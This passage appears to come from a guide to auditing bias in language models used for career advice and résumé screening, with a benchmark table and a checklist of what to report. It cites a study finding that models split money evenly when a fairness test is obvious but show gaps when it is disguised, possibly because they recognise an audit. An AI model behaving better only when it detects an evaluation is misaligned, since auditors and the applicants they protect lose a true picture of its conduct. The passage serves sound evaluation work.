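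Small paired tests can find average differences in tone, but not a tail of rare, extreme wording. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) asked two models for career advice using 30 prompts and eight identities. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used cautious words like "might" and "could" more often with younger men. The study collected only one answer for each combination of model, prompt and identity, so it has no baseline for how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. With 30 prompts, an event that occurs 5% of the time would appear only once or twice per identity.

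### When a model treats a test differently

Models may behave better when a prompt makes the comparison between groups obvious. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting financial help. In one version, the requests differed only in the names, which made the comparison obvious. The other version disguised the comparison by also varying people's circumstances, arranged so that no group had stronger cases overall.

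| | Obvious test | Disguised test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, requests varying by race (median model) | 100% | 2% |
| Equal split, requests varying by gender (median model) | 100% | 28% |
| Average gap by race | $36 | $121 |
| Average gap by gender | $25 | $102 |

Lukk offers three explanations. The models may recognise an audit, they may have learned how to answer prompts that resemble familiar bias tests, or they may treat identical requests the same because there is no reason to treat them differently. The median model split the money equally only 3% of the time when equally obvious requests differed in the cause of the person's need, so the behaviour is specific to race and gender.

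Part of the larger gap could be noise. Lukk averages the absolute size of each model's gap, so random differences raise the average even if they favour no group, whereas an equal split has no such noise. But the format also affected the direction of the results. When models rated one request at a time, they slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants. When they ranked several requests together, they placed Asian claimants slightly behind white ones.

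The résumé experiment is harder for a model to detect as a test than a side-by-side comparison, because each prompt contains only one name. A newer model might still detect an artificial résumé made of standard task descriptions. An auditor can make the test less obvious by using realistic résumés, sending them through the same route as ordinary applications and spreading the matched versions among other work. The judges should also see one summary at a time. If an obvious test and a disguised one give different results, the disguised one is the better guide to the live system.

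### What to report

Each result needs a confidence interval, the number of distinct résumés it is based on and the smallest change the audit could have detected. In the table, "no improvement" means that the audit was large enough to detect an improvement and did not find one.

| What to report | Warning sign | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Large changes after name swaps, at the old threshold | No improvement | The new pipeline has not reduced the tail |
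| Large changes after repetition, at the old threshold | An increase | The model has become less consistent, even if the across/within ratio has fallen |
| Across/within ratio at a new threshold | Still well above 1, although both rates above have fallen | The model is steadier overall, but names still affect it |
| Swaps between names from the same group | As many large changes as between groups | The model reacts to any change of name, not specifically to race or gender |
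| Tail exposure of each group | One group's rate stays higher | That group bears more of the instability |
| Direction of large changes | Clearly more than half go against one group | Directional bias in the tail |
| Average score of each group | A steady difference | A slant too small or too regular to appear in the tail |
| Harmful summaries missed in each group | Lower recall for one group | The flags overlook the kind of fault that this group's summaries have |
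| Repair compared with plain regeneration | Similar success rates | The repair adds little, and regression to the mean explains most of the improvement |
| Ratings from a judge that chose no repairs | No improvement, although the flagged score improves | The repair changes the score without improving the text |
| Obvious and disguised tests | A gap appears only in the disguised test | The obvious test understates the bias |
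| Results for the same applicant across employers | The same people repeatedly get poor summaries | A shared system may be excluding them from much of the market |
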